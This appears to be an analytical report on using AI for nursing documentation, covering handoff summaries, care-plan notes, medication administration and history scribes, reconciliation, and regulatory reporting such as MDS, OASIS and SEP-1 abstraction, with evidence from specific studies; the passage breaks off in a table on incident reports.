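A hospital that adopts AI handoffs should keep time for this conversation, preferably at the bedside, where both nurses can see the patient, the drips and the drains.

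### The review of 117 surgical summaries

In 2026, surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas began using an AI tool that summarizes their postoperative notes for the intensive care nurses who receive the patient. Nurses there then compared AI summaries with surgeon-written ones and presented the results at a conference in October. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that the nurses evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities: whether they were up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, well synthesized and internally consistent.

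The AI summaries did better on seven of the nine, but they were not always accurate or up to date. They replaced abbreviations with plain English and took longer to read. Lindsey Patto, one of the presenters, said that some passages made nurses pause and wonder whether that was what the surgeon had meant.

The nurses are good judges of clarity because they use the summaries, but they could probably tell from the missing abbreviations which version came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings. The two weak points matter most for a child just out of surgery. A clear summary that lists the wrong drain or an outdated drug rate is more dangerous than a cryptic note that leads the nurse to call the surgeon.

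A nurse can't tell from the summary alone whether it is accurate, but the surgeon can, so the surgeon should approve it before the patient arrives. The nurse should also be able to see the original note and the time of the latest information in the summary.

### Training a model to write better notes

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to improve nursing notes by training a small model, Mistral-7B, on expert preferences to rewrite them in a clear, professional format. They used 8,838 notes about intensive care patients with heart failure, written at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A hospital can run a model of this size on its own servers, without sending patient data elsewhere.

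They used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of texts. For each original note *x*, the model receives a preferred version *w* and a rejected version *l*. Training reduces this quantity:

−log σ( β [ log( π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*) ) − log( π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, and π₀ is the probability that the untrained model assigns to it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The quantity falls as the preferred version becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred versions were expert-verified GPT rewrites, while the rejected versions included the untrained model's rewrites and the nurses' original notes.

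Experts then rated 100 notes of each kind on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the average accuracy score from 65 to 80, completeness from 63 to 77 and readability from 76 to 87. The GPT rewrites scored 94 for accuracy.

These scores do not show that the rewritten notes were true to the originals. In the paper's own example, a nurse wrote that staff had lowered a ventilator's PEEP (the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths) to 7.5 and its inspiratory pressure to 22. The trained model's version said that inspiratory pressure fell "from 12 to 7.5", which mislabeled the PEEP and left out the 22. It also included starting values for the pressure, the oxygen level and the breathing ratio that were not in the nurse's note. The untrained model also mislabeled the pressures but added no starting values.

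In the paper, experts gave the original note only 60 for accuracy, less than the trained model's average. But the original is the only evidence of what happened, and rewriting it can't add true facts about the patient, so the experts were probably rating how precise and professional the notes sounded. Training the model to reject the nurse's own wording may also have taught it to add detail. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but hospitals should still score a note's style separately from its agreement with the source.

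### Where Mercy's 83% comes from

McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that "Mercy Health" cut documentation time for end-of-shift notes by 83%. The health system is Mercy, based in St. Louis, not the Ohio system called Mercy Health.

*Beyond the Note*, a set of slides by a Mercy director (Denison, 2026), is the source closest to the measurement. It lists 45 seconds for an AI-generated note and 271 seconds for a manual one, a reduction of 83%. It also lists an unexplained second manual time of 193 seconds, which would make the reduction 77%. Epic, which developed the tool with Mercy, reports a fall from 3.5 minutes to about 32 seconds, or 85%.

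These figures are for one note about one patient. At the start of the shift, the nurse selects up to five care plan goals. Near the end, the software drafts a note, with citations, on the patient's progress toward them, and the nurse edits and signs it. Denison does not specify how many notes Mercy timed or whether the 45 seconds include choosing the goals.

Total time spent on these notes fell by much less than 83% because nurses now write many more of them. Epic's *AI operations* quotes Mercy as reporting a 225% improvement over the care plan notes filed the year before. If that means 3.25 notes for every earlier one, 271 seconds of manual work became 146 seconds (3.25 × 45), a drop of 46%. With the 193-second figure, the drop is 24%.

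Other hospitals save less per note. Epic's average across its customers is about one minute. UNC Health in North Carolina reports saving 28,000 hours on more than a million notes, or at most 100 seconds each.

Mercy's nurses used 93% of the generated notes, and about 84% of some 3,000 ratings were positive. One nurse liked the tool because "I don't have to remember everything I did all day". That is a relief after a long shift, but a nurse who doesn't think back over the day is unlikely to notice what the draft left out.

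### Automate the care plan or drop it?

Before the AI project, one nurse at Mercy asked why the care plan existed, and another said that nobody actively updated it.

The best argument for automating care plans is that hospitals can't abolish them, because Medicare requires a current plan for every patient. AI makes these plans easy to produce. People may also read the notes once they are complete. Epic quotes a Mercy physician who reads them before morning rounds, and WakeMed, a hospital system in North Carolina, shares them with patients' families.

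However, a note drafted from flowsheets, orders and medication records contains few new facts. It gives colleagues more to read and creates another place for errors. If nobody thinks about the care plan, automating it only makes it look as though someone did. By reducing the work of drafting, automation also makes it easier for managers to keep a document that nobody needs.

Simplification has also saved more time so far than AI notes. Before Mercy introduced AI care plan notes, it removed redundant flowsheet entries, and average documentation time fell from 167 to 130 minutes (Mercy, 2024). Epic estimates that AI notes save some nurses 8–10 minutes in a 12-hour shift. Sutter Health in California simplified both flowsheets and care plans, and *Smarter Charting Enables More Patient Connections* (Borchert, 2025) reports 18% less time spent charting. The Mercy and Sutter figures are the health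 systems' own before-and-after comparisons, but Mercy's saving is large enough to justify trying to delete redundant entries first.

A hospital should therefore shorten the plan before automating it. Medicare's rule sets no length and allows the nursing plan to be part of one shared with other professions. The patient's main problems, a few goals and the care nurses intend to give are usually enough. The hospital can drop standard goals that appear in every patient's plan, such as "will remain free of falls", unless a rule requires them or they change what someone does. EHR logs can show which sections colleagues open. The nurse should still choose the goals, because that is the part that requires her judgment. AI can then draft the progress note.

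## Medication records

A wrong entry in the medication administration record (MAR) can lead the next nurse to repeat or omit a dose. A hospital might use AI for three tasks: taking a history of the drugs a patient uses at home, reconciling medication lists when the patient enters or leaves the hospital, and recording that a nurse gave a dose. LLMs can help with the first two. Barcode scanners and infusion pumps already handle most dose recording, and they are more reliable than a tool that listens.

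### One dose, from order to reassessment

In this example, a patient with a broken hip is due 5 mg of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The table shows the tablet's path through a hospital that uses barcode scanning.

| Step | What happens | What ordinary software records |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A prescriber chooses the drug, dose, route and timing | The order, which also appears in the MAR |
| Pharmacy check | A pharmacist looks for unsuitable doses, allergies and interactions | The pharmacist's approval |
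| Dispensing | The nurse takes the tablet from a locked cabinet | Who opened the cabinet, when, and what they took |
| Scanning | The nurse scans the wristband and the package | Patient, drug, strength, time and user |
| Administration | The patient swallows the tablet | Nothing (for an infusion, a connected pump records the rate and volume) |
| MAR entry | The nurse confirms the dose or gives a reason for withholding it | The scanned details and the nurse's signature |
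| Reassessment | The nurse asks about the pain again | A reminder that the new score is due |

A scan can show that a nurse had the right tablet beside the right wristband at 14:05, but only the nurse can see whether the patient swallowed it.

Generative AI could help at the pharmacy check. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM as a medication safety aid in 16 clinical specialties (*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*). When reassessing pain, the nurse can dictate the new score like any other flowsheet entry.

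### What barcode scanning prevents

When the nurse scans the wristband and the package, the software checks them against the order and warns her if they don't match. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compared units with and without scanning at an academic medical center that was introducing it. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses. The error rate, excluding early and late doses, was 11.5% on units without scanning and 6.8% on units with it. The rate of errors that could have harmed the patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Mistakes in copying affected 6.1% of orders on units without scanning and none on units with it.

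*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of ways to reduce medication errors. In one, from an American emergency department, the error rate fell from 2.96% to 0.76% after scanning began. That is a steeper drop, but it is based on about 20 errors before and five after. None of the AI charting tools in the earlier sections has evidence this good that it makes care safer.

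Scanning does less to prevent late doses. It can't speed up a nurse whose patients are all due their drugs at the same time. Late doses became 27% less common in the 2010 study, but *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) cites four systematic reviews that together suggest little effect on timing.

Most of this research comes from the United States, where hospitals usually supply drugs in single-dose packages. British wards mostly keep drugs in their original packs, and patients often bring their own, with barcodes that may differ from those on the hospital's stock. A hospital outside the United States should find out how many of its doses it can scan before relying on the American results.

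### How nurses work around the scanner

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 kinds of workaround in a study of five American hospitals. Nurses put copies of patients' wristband barcodes on doorjambs, carts and their belt rings. Some scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package. Some charted a dose before the patient had swallowed it, because the software prompted them for the entry right after the scan. In another example, a nurse scans a 10 mg syringe of morphine, gives the 4 mg that the physician ordered, and leaves the record showing 10 mg because correcting it takes extra steps.

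Most of these nurses were trying to get drugs to patients with equipment that didn't work well. The researchers found 31 causes, including smudged labels, soaked or missing wristbands, failing batteries and carts too big for the patient's room.

Hospitals often look at override logs to see whether nurses are scanning. In one month at four hospitals, nurses charted 10.3% of doses without a confirming scan of the drug. But these logs miss some workarounds, such as scanning a copy of the patient's wristband kept on a doorjamb, because the nurse doesn't have to override anything. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues observed nurses directly in Dutch hospitals and saw workarounds in 66% of 5,793 administrations. The most common was not scanning at all. The odds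 of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround, although a hectic shift could cause both workarounds and errors.

ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety group, still listed barcode workarounds among its top ten concerns for 2024, according to Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024). A hospital that wants a more accurate MAR should therefore repair its labels, wristbands and scanners before looking for an AI product. Managers should also watch some medication rounds, because they can't tell from the logs whether a nurse scanned a barcode on the doorjamb instead of the one on the patient's wristband.

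### What connected infusion pumps add

An IV pump that exchanges data with the EHR can record part of the administration automatically. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (2023) describes how this works. The nurse scans a barcode, and the EHR sends the order to the correct channel of the pump. The nurse then checks the settings on the pump's screen and accepts them, which takes about 86% fewer keystrokes than programming by hand. During the infusion, the pump sends data back to the EHR, so the nurse doesn't have to type them. Nurses still program pumps by hand in emergencies and when the system is down.

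The evidence on safety is weaker than for barcodes. One study in the review by Eze and colleagues examined about 350 infusions before three American hospitals connected their pumps and about as many afterwards. Total errors fell from 115 to 97 per 100 infusions (one infusion can have several), and errors with high-risk drugs fell from 12.8 to 6.8. Administration errors alone fell from 41 to 32, a difference that could be due to chance.

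The pump's record doesn't show which patient the pump is connected to. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (2026), an expert panel's report, notes that the user still has to make sure the infusion goes to the right patient. Barcodes help with this too. In a simulation with 24 nurses, also in the review, nurses corrected 88% of wrong-patient errors with a barcode-reading pump and 46% with a traditional pump. They corrected only 60% of wrong-drug errors with either pump.

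Automatic pump programming has the same weakness as draft and sign. An American medication manager quoted in *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* (2023) described the nurse's part as clicking "yes, I accept, I accept". If the order is wrong and the nurse accepts it without reading it, the pump will deliver the wrong dose and accurately record what it delivered.

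### Why a listening tool should not record doses

A nurse who signs a MAR entry attests that she gave this drug to this patient, in this amount, at this time. A microphone picks up only what people say. If a nurse says, "Here's your oxycodone," the patient may answer that he would rather wait, or he may nod and leave the tablet on the table. The nurse may also mention a drug she plans to give later or one a colleague gave an hour ago. An LLM can mistake any of these for a dose given, as one did when it summarized the calls about heart attack patients.

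A scan is better evidence because it links a specific package to a specific wristband, to the minute, without software having to interpret a sentence. But it doesn't prove that the patient took the drug. The nurse has to add that from what she saw, and she can face discipline if the entry is false.

Software that asks nurses to confirm a dose straight after the scan, as in the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, encourages them to sign too early. The scan should therefore fill in the patient, drug, strength and time, and the nurse should confirm the amount once the patient has taken it.

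Recording speech could be useful during a cardiac arrest, when nobody can stop to scan medications. A timestamped recording of each "epinephrine, one milligram, given" would help the team reconstruct the sequence afterwards. A nurse who was there should still confirm every dose before it enters the MAR.

### Refused, late and controlled doses

A refused or withheld dose leaves little for a scanner to record, but colleagues need to know why it wasn't given. In another study that Eze and colleagues reviewed, researchers audited 6,019 doses due to patients at an American hospital. Nurses had omitted 756, and the researchers found no explanation for 313 of these (41%).

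Dictation could help nurses record why a patient missed a dose. A nurse can choose "refused" from the menu and add aloud, "She says it makes her dizzy when she stands up." The physician learns much more from that than from the menu option, and may prescribe a different drug. The nurse should choose the status herself because a refused dose, a deliberately withheld dose and a drug that is out of stock call for different responses.

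Late doses also tempt some nurses to tidy the record. For *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025), Debono, Greenfield and colleagues observed nurses at two Australian hospitals over 91 shifts. Some nurses marked overdue drugs as "delayed" to clear an alert, and some signed for drugs before giving them. At one hospital, the alert appeared beside the patient's name in the ward list, where colleagues could see it, and nurses took it as a sign that they had failed. At the other, it appeared only in the patient's chart, and nurses generally treated it as a reminder. The fieldwork is probably much older than the paper, but hospitals still use such alerts. A tool that drafted a plausible reason for each late dose would make it even easier to tidy the record without explaining what happened.

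Controlled drugs such as oxycodone need extra records, partly because staff sometimes steal them. At the Australian hospitals, two nurses had to check the order, count the stock, watch the drug being prepared and given, dispose of anything left over, and sign both a register and the patient's chart. But the second nurse sometimes signed when the drug was ready and never went to the bedside.

Ordinary software can check the arithmetic when a nurse discards part of a dose. If she takes out 10 mg of morphine and gives 4 mg, the record should show that a colleague watched her discard the other 6 mg. AI might also find suspicious patterns over several months. Neither can witness the disposal, so no tool should fill in the second nurse's confirmation.

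### Taking a medication history

When a patient arrives, a nurse, pharmacist or physician asks which drugs the patient takes at home, at what strength, how often and why. AI is better suited to drafting this record than to charting doses because the information comes from a conversation, and staff can check the draft against the packages or the pharmacy's records.

Ambient tools still transcribe drug names incorrectly. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes the use of Epic's scribe in an Amsterdam cardiology department. The scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as the Dutch word for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, as a statement that the patient was having no fun. A nurse would spot both errors, but might not notice if the software replaced one heart drug with another.

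Meijer and de Jong favor giving the scribe access to the chart so that it can, for example, match a patient's mention of a "diuretic" to the furosemide 20 mg once daily on the medication list. This is sensible for a clinic note but risky in a medication history, which is meant to find out whether the patient actually takes what the chart lists. If the patient stopped the furosemide a month ago, the completed entry hides that. The draft should show what the patient said next to what the chart contains.

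Much of the information a medication record needs is printed on the package, and people may not read it aloud. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested whether video would help an AI scribe. Ten Australian pharmacists recorded 110 interviews in pairs, with one playing the patient and the other wearing smart glasses with a camera. The researchers used ten recordings to refine their instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and tested it on the other 100, first with video and sound, then with sound alone.

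With video, the scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (about 2%), entering 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. With sound alone, it got 410 wrong (19%). The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Information | Video and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name, date of birth and allergies | 96% | 91% |
| Drug name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
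| Reason for taking it | 99% | 99% |
| Other notes | 98% | 99% |
| All data points | 98% | 81% |

Most of the difference came from omissions, which numbered 358 with sound alone. The pharmacists could see the strength on the package, so they often had no reason to say it. A nurse without a camera could probably remove much of the difference by reading each label aloud, although the study did not test this. The researchers had also developed their instructions for video, so better instructions might improve the result for sound.

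Omissions were safer than wrong entries because the scribe marked the information as missing, which would prompt a nurse to ask. Wrong entries were harder to notice. The scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy, and a combined prostate drug, dutasteride with tamsulosin, as solifenacin with tamsulosin. It also changed a "when required" instruction to one or two tablets at night. Video leaves far fewer errors to correct, but a nurse can't find most of them by looking for blanks. She should instead compare each drug with the picture of its label, which the scribe also saved.

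### What 98% accuracy means for ten drugs

The simulated patients took an average of 3.7 drugs, but many older patients take more. For a patient with ten, the same form would contain five fields for each drug and three for the patient:

10 × 5 + 3 = 53 data points

At the study's error rate with video, the scribe would make 53 × 46/2,160, or about 1.1 errors in this history. If errors were independent, the chance of an error-free history would be (1 − 46/2,160)⁵³, or about 32%, so a scribe that is 98% accurate would make at least one mistake for about two out of three such patients. Most of these mistakes would be wrong entries. With sound alone, the scribe would make about ten errors per patient, mostly visible gaps.

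As with dictated charting, the true share is probably higher because errors cluster. Accuracy on drug names ranged from 89% to 100% depending on which pharmacist did the interview.

Performance on a ward could easily be worse. The pharmacists worked in quiet, well-lit rooms with newly printed labels and mostly common drugs. They had most of the packages they discussed on hand, whereas real patients often come without theirs. *Patient-Centered Televisit for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Discharge Transitions* (2025) reports that the pharmacists in that study found video useful for confirming what patients took, but that patients did not always have their drugs ready. Some could read out a label without understanding how to take the drug. In an emergency department, the patient may be confused, and a relative may be describing a pill from memory by only its size and color.

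The study also tested only whether the scribe captured the interview. If a patient says she takes a tablet every morning but has not opened the box since spring, her medication history will be wrong even if the transcript is perfect. A newer model would probably misread fewer labels, but it would not fix this problem.

### Allergies and sound-alike names

AI scribes' errors also tend to concentrate in the allergy and medication fields, so these need the closest check. The prawn error may have occurred because the form asked about medication allergies and a prawn isn't a drug. As with normal findings, a tool should enter "no known allergies" only when the patient has said so. The nurse should also record the reaction, because nausea after an antibiotic calls for a different response from a swollen throat.

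Some drug names are easy to confuse when spoken quickly, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, which treats itching and anxiety. At the bedside, scanning can catch this mistake because the two packages have different barcodes. A tool that takes dictation about a hospital patient can compare the name with the current orders and prompt the nurse if nothing matches. That check doesn't work for a medication history, since the patient's home drugs may not be in the chart yet. Asking what the drug is for usually shows which one is meant, and the software should flag an answer that doesn't fit the name.

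### Reconciling medication lists

Medication reconciliation compares the patient's medication history with the hospital's orders, and again at discharge. Mistakes are common without AI. Pharmacy Times' *Medication Reconciliation* (2026) reports them in up to 67% of patients at admission and roughly 36% at discharge.

*AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* (Tabja Bortesi, Becerra and colleagues, 2026) divides reconciliation into building the medication history, finding discrepancies between lists and resolving them. The review found 94 studies that applied AI to reconciliation. All of them dealt with building the history, two also looked for discrepancies, and none tried to resolve them. Only one study tested how people used a tool. The search ended in June 2024, so the review missed most work with recent LLMs.

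Later studies have also tended to focus on extracting information. *A conversational artificial intelligence agent for medication reconciliation and review* (2025) describes a voice agent that goes through the medication list with the patient, corrects differences and asks about other drugs. The underlying model extracted 18 details from each prescription with 98.3% accuracy. At that rate, it would make about three errors for a patient with ten prescriptions (180 details).

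Hospitals exchange records in a standard format called FHIR, which often identifies drugs by numeric codes inside several layers of data. Software has to turn this data into text before an LLM can use it. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested four ways of doing this with five models and 200 synthetic patients, and measured how well the models extracted the drug names. A good model may still miss drugs if the software presents them badly, so a hospital buying such a tool should test it with its own records.

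When two medication lists use the same codes, ordinary software can mark every drug that appears on only one of them or has a different dose, so finding discrepancies often doesn't require an LLM. LLMs are more useful when part of the information is in free text, such as "we halved her diuretic last week" in a letter.

Resolving discrepancies is harder because many are deliberate. Eze and colleagues include a study of 200 older heart patients at a small rural hospital, where advanced practice nurses took charge of reconciliation. Unintended discrepancies fell from 5.1 to 0.3 per patient. New drugs that clinicians had added on purpose stayed at about 1.8 per patient, and a tool that treated every difference as an error would have flagged those too.

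Suppose a blood thinner is on a patient's home medication list but not on the discharge list. The surgeon may have stopped it because of bleeding, or someone may have forgotten to restart it after the operation. An LLM can search the notes for an explanation and show it to the nurse. If it finds none, the nurse needs to call the prescriber before the patient goes home.

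## Reports to state and federal agencies

Nurses prepare reports for state and federal agencies, which use them to set payments, rate providers, track disease and investigate harm. An error in a report may not hurt the patient it describes, but it can change what Medicare pays or how a nursing home compares with others nearby.

### Who files what, and by when

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) designs the two longest reports. The Minimum Data Set (MDS) describes a nursing home resident's health, abilities and treatment. The Outcome and Assessment Information Set (OASIS) does the same for adults who receive skilled care at home. The table compares them with the other main reports.

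| Report | Who prepares it | Deadline | Main source | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | Nursing home staff, with a registered nurse coordinating | Within 14 days of admission, then at least quarterly; Medicare stays need an extra one in the first days | Examination, interviews and chart | Daily payment rate, public ratings |
| OASIS | A registered nurse or therapist | Within 5 days of the start of care, then every 60 days and at discharge | Home visit | Payment, public ratings |
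| Incident reports | The facility, from staff accounts | Set by each state; in California, hospitals have 5 days for serious events, or 24 hours if the danger continues | Staff accounts and chart | Inspections, fines, the facility's license |
| Disease reports | Clinicians, laboratories and schools | Set by each state, from an immediate call to several days | Diagnoses and test results | Penalties under state law |
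| Immunization reports | Whoever gives the vaccine; schools report totals | Set by each state, usually yearly for schools | Vaccination records | School attendance, outbreak planning |
| Hospital quality measures | Nurses in the quality department, or a contractor | Usually months after discharge | Bills, coded data and notes | Medicare payment, public ratings |

*MDS Training Session 6*, slides from North Carolina's health department, shows how MDS answers become a five-character payment code. Four characters place the resident in payment groups for physical and occupational therapy, speech therapy, nursing, and non-therapy services such as drugs. The fifth gives the type of assessment. Changing one answer can therefore move a resident into another group and change the daily rate. Everyone who completes part of the form signs it, and the person who selects an answer is mainly responsible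 for its accuracy, even if software suggested it.

A nursing home that doesn't meet the reporting requirements loses two percentage points of its annual payment increase, as CMS (2026) explains in its April fact sheet. The increase for fiscal 2027 is 2.4%, so that home would get 0.4%.

Reporting requirements are also growing. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2027 Skilled Nursing Facility Prospective Payment System Final Rule* (2026) will give nursing homes about 45 days after each quarter to submit MDS data for the quality program, instead of four and a half months. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit care providers, dates this change to January 2027 and cites CMS's estimate that about 98% of assessments already meet that deadline. The bigger change comes in October 2029, when homes will have to submit the MDS for all newly admitted residents in skilled care, whoever pays. Home health agencies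 already do this with OASIS. From January 2027, assessments of new patients outside Medicare and Medicaid will also count toward an agency's payment increase, according to LeadingAge (2026).

### Disease and immunization reports

Disease and immunization reports are the easiest to automate because most of the data already exist as codes. When a clinician enters a diagnosis of measles or the laboratory posts a positive test, the EHR can check the code against a list of reportable conditions, build a report from the patient's record and send it to the health department. This electronic case reporting follows fixed rules and doesn't need an LLM. For vaccinations, the nurse records the product, lot number and date, often by scanning the package, and the EHR sends them to the state's immunization registry. With some exceptions, Medicare pays less to hospitals that don't send both kinds of report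 electronically.

The rules work only on what someone has coded. A clinician who suspects measles should call the health department before the test comes back. A school nurse who sees six vomiting children from the same class has no diagnosis code that could trigger a report, and she has to decide whether this is an outbreak.

School nurses could gain more from AI when they report immunizations, because many families bring the records on paper. The nurse compares each child's vaccinations with the state's requirements, and the school reports how many children are up to date, how many are exempt and how many are neither. An LLM that can read images could transcribe a certificate, even one in another language, and ordinary software could then check the dates against the schedule. Nurses should look in the state registry first, since a record there needs no transcription. They should also compare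 every transcribed date with the certificate, because a misread date could keep a vaccinated child out of school.

### How an LLM abstracts a quality measure

Medicare calculates some hospital quality measures from bills, and hospital software calculates others from coded data. For the rest, an abstractor, often a nurse, reads the chart and answers a list of questions. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that quality reporting took a single hospital more than 100,000 person-hours (the work of about 50 full-time employees) and $5 million a year.

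One of the hardest measures is SEP-1, which covers severe sepsis and septic shock, life-threatening reactions to infection. The abstractor works through a 63-step protocol, and a case passes only if the care met every requirement that applied to the patient. One requirement concerns giving 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight. For a patient who weighs 80 kg, that is 2,400 mL, so 1,500 mL would be 900 mL short.

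The software first has to find the patient's weight, the fluid orders, the infusion records and the physicians' notes from those hours. In a study of heart registries, *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), the LLM was given only the parts of the record that trained abstractors had selected for each set of questions. Like the shortlist of flowsheet rows in charting tools, this selection can leave out the answer.

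Next, the software applies the rule. Calculating that 1,500 is less than 2,400 doesn't require an LLM, but an LLM is useful for finding an exception. SEP-1 accepts a smaller volume if the physician documents a good reason, so a note that reads "limiting fluids to 1.5 liters because of heart failure" could change the result from fail to pass.

The LLM should then cite that sentence with its answer, as some handoff tools do. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a research tool that works this way.

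Finally, the software should flag doubtful cases. If the physician wrote only "careful with fluids", a person should decide whether that meets the rule. One way to find such cases is to ask the LLM the same question several times and see whether the answers match. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) did this at the University of California San Diego, where an LLM answers 17 of the questions in the SEP-1 protocol. Over three months, the log collected 3,766 answers, with a median of 63 per patient. Disagreement is a useful warning, but an LLM that misapplies the rule can give the same wrong answer every time.

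### How often LLMs agree with human abstractors

The heart registry study, from August 2026, is the most informative because it separates easy questions from hard ones. It used two American College of Cardiology registries at two hospitals. The LLM answered 96% of questions correctly in the simplest category and 62% in the most ambiguous. Human abstractors agreed with each other about 98% of the time overall, but the study did not record their agreement by category, so they may also have disagreed more on the hard questions. The abstractors worked for Carta Healthcare, which sells chart abstraction.

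Average accuracy would hide this difference. On a form with 80 of the simplest questions and 20 of the most ambiguous, the LLM would be right 89% of the time, and about 70% of its errors would be on the 20 ambiguous ones. A hospital should therefore ask for accuracy by type of question and have its abstractors answer the ambiguous questions themselves.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, published a month earlier, reports that abstraction with an LLM agreed closely with human reviewers and took over 90% less time. The LLM also found an outcome that the reviewers had missed. However, this was a well-defined research task, probably closer to the easier parts of a quality measure.

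The best evidence on SEP-1 itself is a trial by Boussina and colleagues, published in June 2026. They used an LLM to check the care of 301 emergency patients at UCSD, and its results matched expert review in 92% of cases, compared with 90% in an earlier report on the system. These figures are less impressive because about 78% of the patients' care met the measure, so a program that passed everyone would have matched the experts about 78% of the time. The experts also belonged to the study team and improved the system as they reviewed its decisions.

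However, the LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from July 2024, and a current model would probably do better. The measure is also strict. If any wrong answer to the 17 questions changed the verdict, and errors were independent, the LLM would have to answer 99.5% of the questions correctly to get 92% of verdicts right. In practice, some wrong answers don't change the verdict, because the patient fails for another reason or the question doesn't apply.

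UCSD has to report only 20 SEP-1 cases a month, about four months after discharge. At the trial's error rate, the LLM would get one or two of the 20 wrong, and a nurse can check all 20. UCSD has replaced its outside contractor with AI and human review. More importantly, the LLM lets the hospital also check the patients outside the sample, while staff still remember what happened.

### Why the MDS and OASIS still need a nurse

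Much of the information for the MDS and OASIS isn't in any chart until a nurse examines the patient. The two forms also mix very different kinds of questions, as these examples from OASIS show:

| Where the answer comes from | Examples | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coded data | Date of referral, date of hospital discharge | Copy the date for the nurse to confirm |
| Lists and notes | High-risk drugs and the reasons for taking them | Find the evidence and suggest an answer |
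| Examination | Ability to walk 50 feet with two turns, stage of a pressure ulcer | Take dictation and flag contradictions |
| Interview | Repeating three words, questions about mood | Record the answers and show the total for checking |

CMS's *Outcome and Assessment Information Set OASIS-E2 Manual* (2025) requires the clinician to see the patient during a home visit for every assessment except those for a transfer to a hospital or other inpatient facility, or a death at home. Licensed practical nurses and home health aides may not be responsible for completing the assessment. Most answers describe the patient during the visit and the 24 hours before it. If the patient's ability varied, the clinician reports what was true for more than half of that time. The clinician may not simply carry over answers from the last assessment.

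A hospital's discharge summary may describe a patient as able to dress himself, but at home the nurse sees that he can't reach the wardrobe and that his daughter has to hand him his shirt. An LLM that searched the records would choose the wrong answer about his ability to dress and cite the discharge summary as evidence. CMS tells home health agencies to base such answers on their own staff's assessment, not directly on documents from an earlier setting.

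CMS has also limited what software may do with OASIS. The draft manual of November 2025 prohibited an agency's software from answering or generating the response for the clinician. The final version, which took effect in April, prohibits it only from generating "a final code" and makes the clinician responsible for the choice (CMS, 2026). Home Care Alliance of Massachusetts' *Regulatory Brief* concludes that software may now gather information and suggest answers. That is the natural reading, but the remaining safeguard, the clinician's responsibility for the choice, has the same weakness as draft and sign.

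The safeguard could be stronger if the nurse answers before seeing the software's suggestion. *RAI for the RAI*, a commentary by the consultancy zPAX, advises nursing homes to avoid tools that suggest MDS answers and to use AI to confirm what staff have observed. It reports no test results, but the advice is sound for examination and interview items. The software can still flag a conflict after the nurse answers, such as when she coded the patient as walking independently but the previous day's note mentions a helper. If she sees a suggested answer first, she may look for signs that it is right. There is less reason to withhold suggestions for dates and drug lists.

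The definitions also change often. CMS published the final October 2025 version of its *Minimum Data Set (MDS) 3.0 Resident Assessment Instrument (RAI) Manual* on August 29. It revised the manual on September 24, a week before it took effect, to match new wording on falls. A vendor has to update its tool just as fast, or the tool will apply the old rule.

None of the abstraction studies above tested an MDS or OASIS tool. Their results don't show how well such a tool would work, because they measured whether an LLM could find what a chart contained. A nursing home or home health agency should ask vendors for a study in which a second nurse assessed the same patients within the same period, without seeing the tool's suggestions. Agreement with the nurse who used the tool isn't enough, since seeing its answer may have influenced hers.

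### Incident reports and Project NARRATE

An incident report describes an event that harmed a patient or could have, such as a fall or a wrong dose. States differ widely on which events a hospital must report. Federal rules require nursing homes to report alleged abuse to the state within two hours and the results of their investigation within five working days. The first report needs only a few facts and should not be delayed so that software can polish it. AI can help more with the investigation report, which has to explain why the event happened.

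In *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)*, Teo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an ambient AI scribe that drafts internal incident investigation reports at Singapore General Hospital. An American hospital could use the same method to prepare the facts it sends to a state agency.

After investigating, the nursing supervisor tells the software what happened, what harm resulted, what caused or limited it, and what staff have done since. An LLM arranges this under the headings situation, background, assessment and recommendation, with a visible placeholder for anything important she hasn't mentioned. She fills the gaps, corrects the text and copies it into the incident reporting system.

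The researchers compared 75 reports that supervisors wrote by hand in mid-2025 with 75 that supervisors made with the tool in early 2026. All the reports were about falls or medication incidents. Two reviewers, who did not know which method the supervisor had used, scored each report for completeness on nine items worth up to two points each and rated the writing from 1 to 5.

| Measure | By hand | With the tool |
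|---|---|---|
| Completeness, total | 11.8 | 13.6 |
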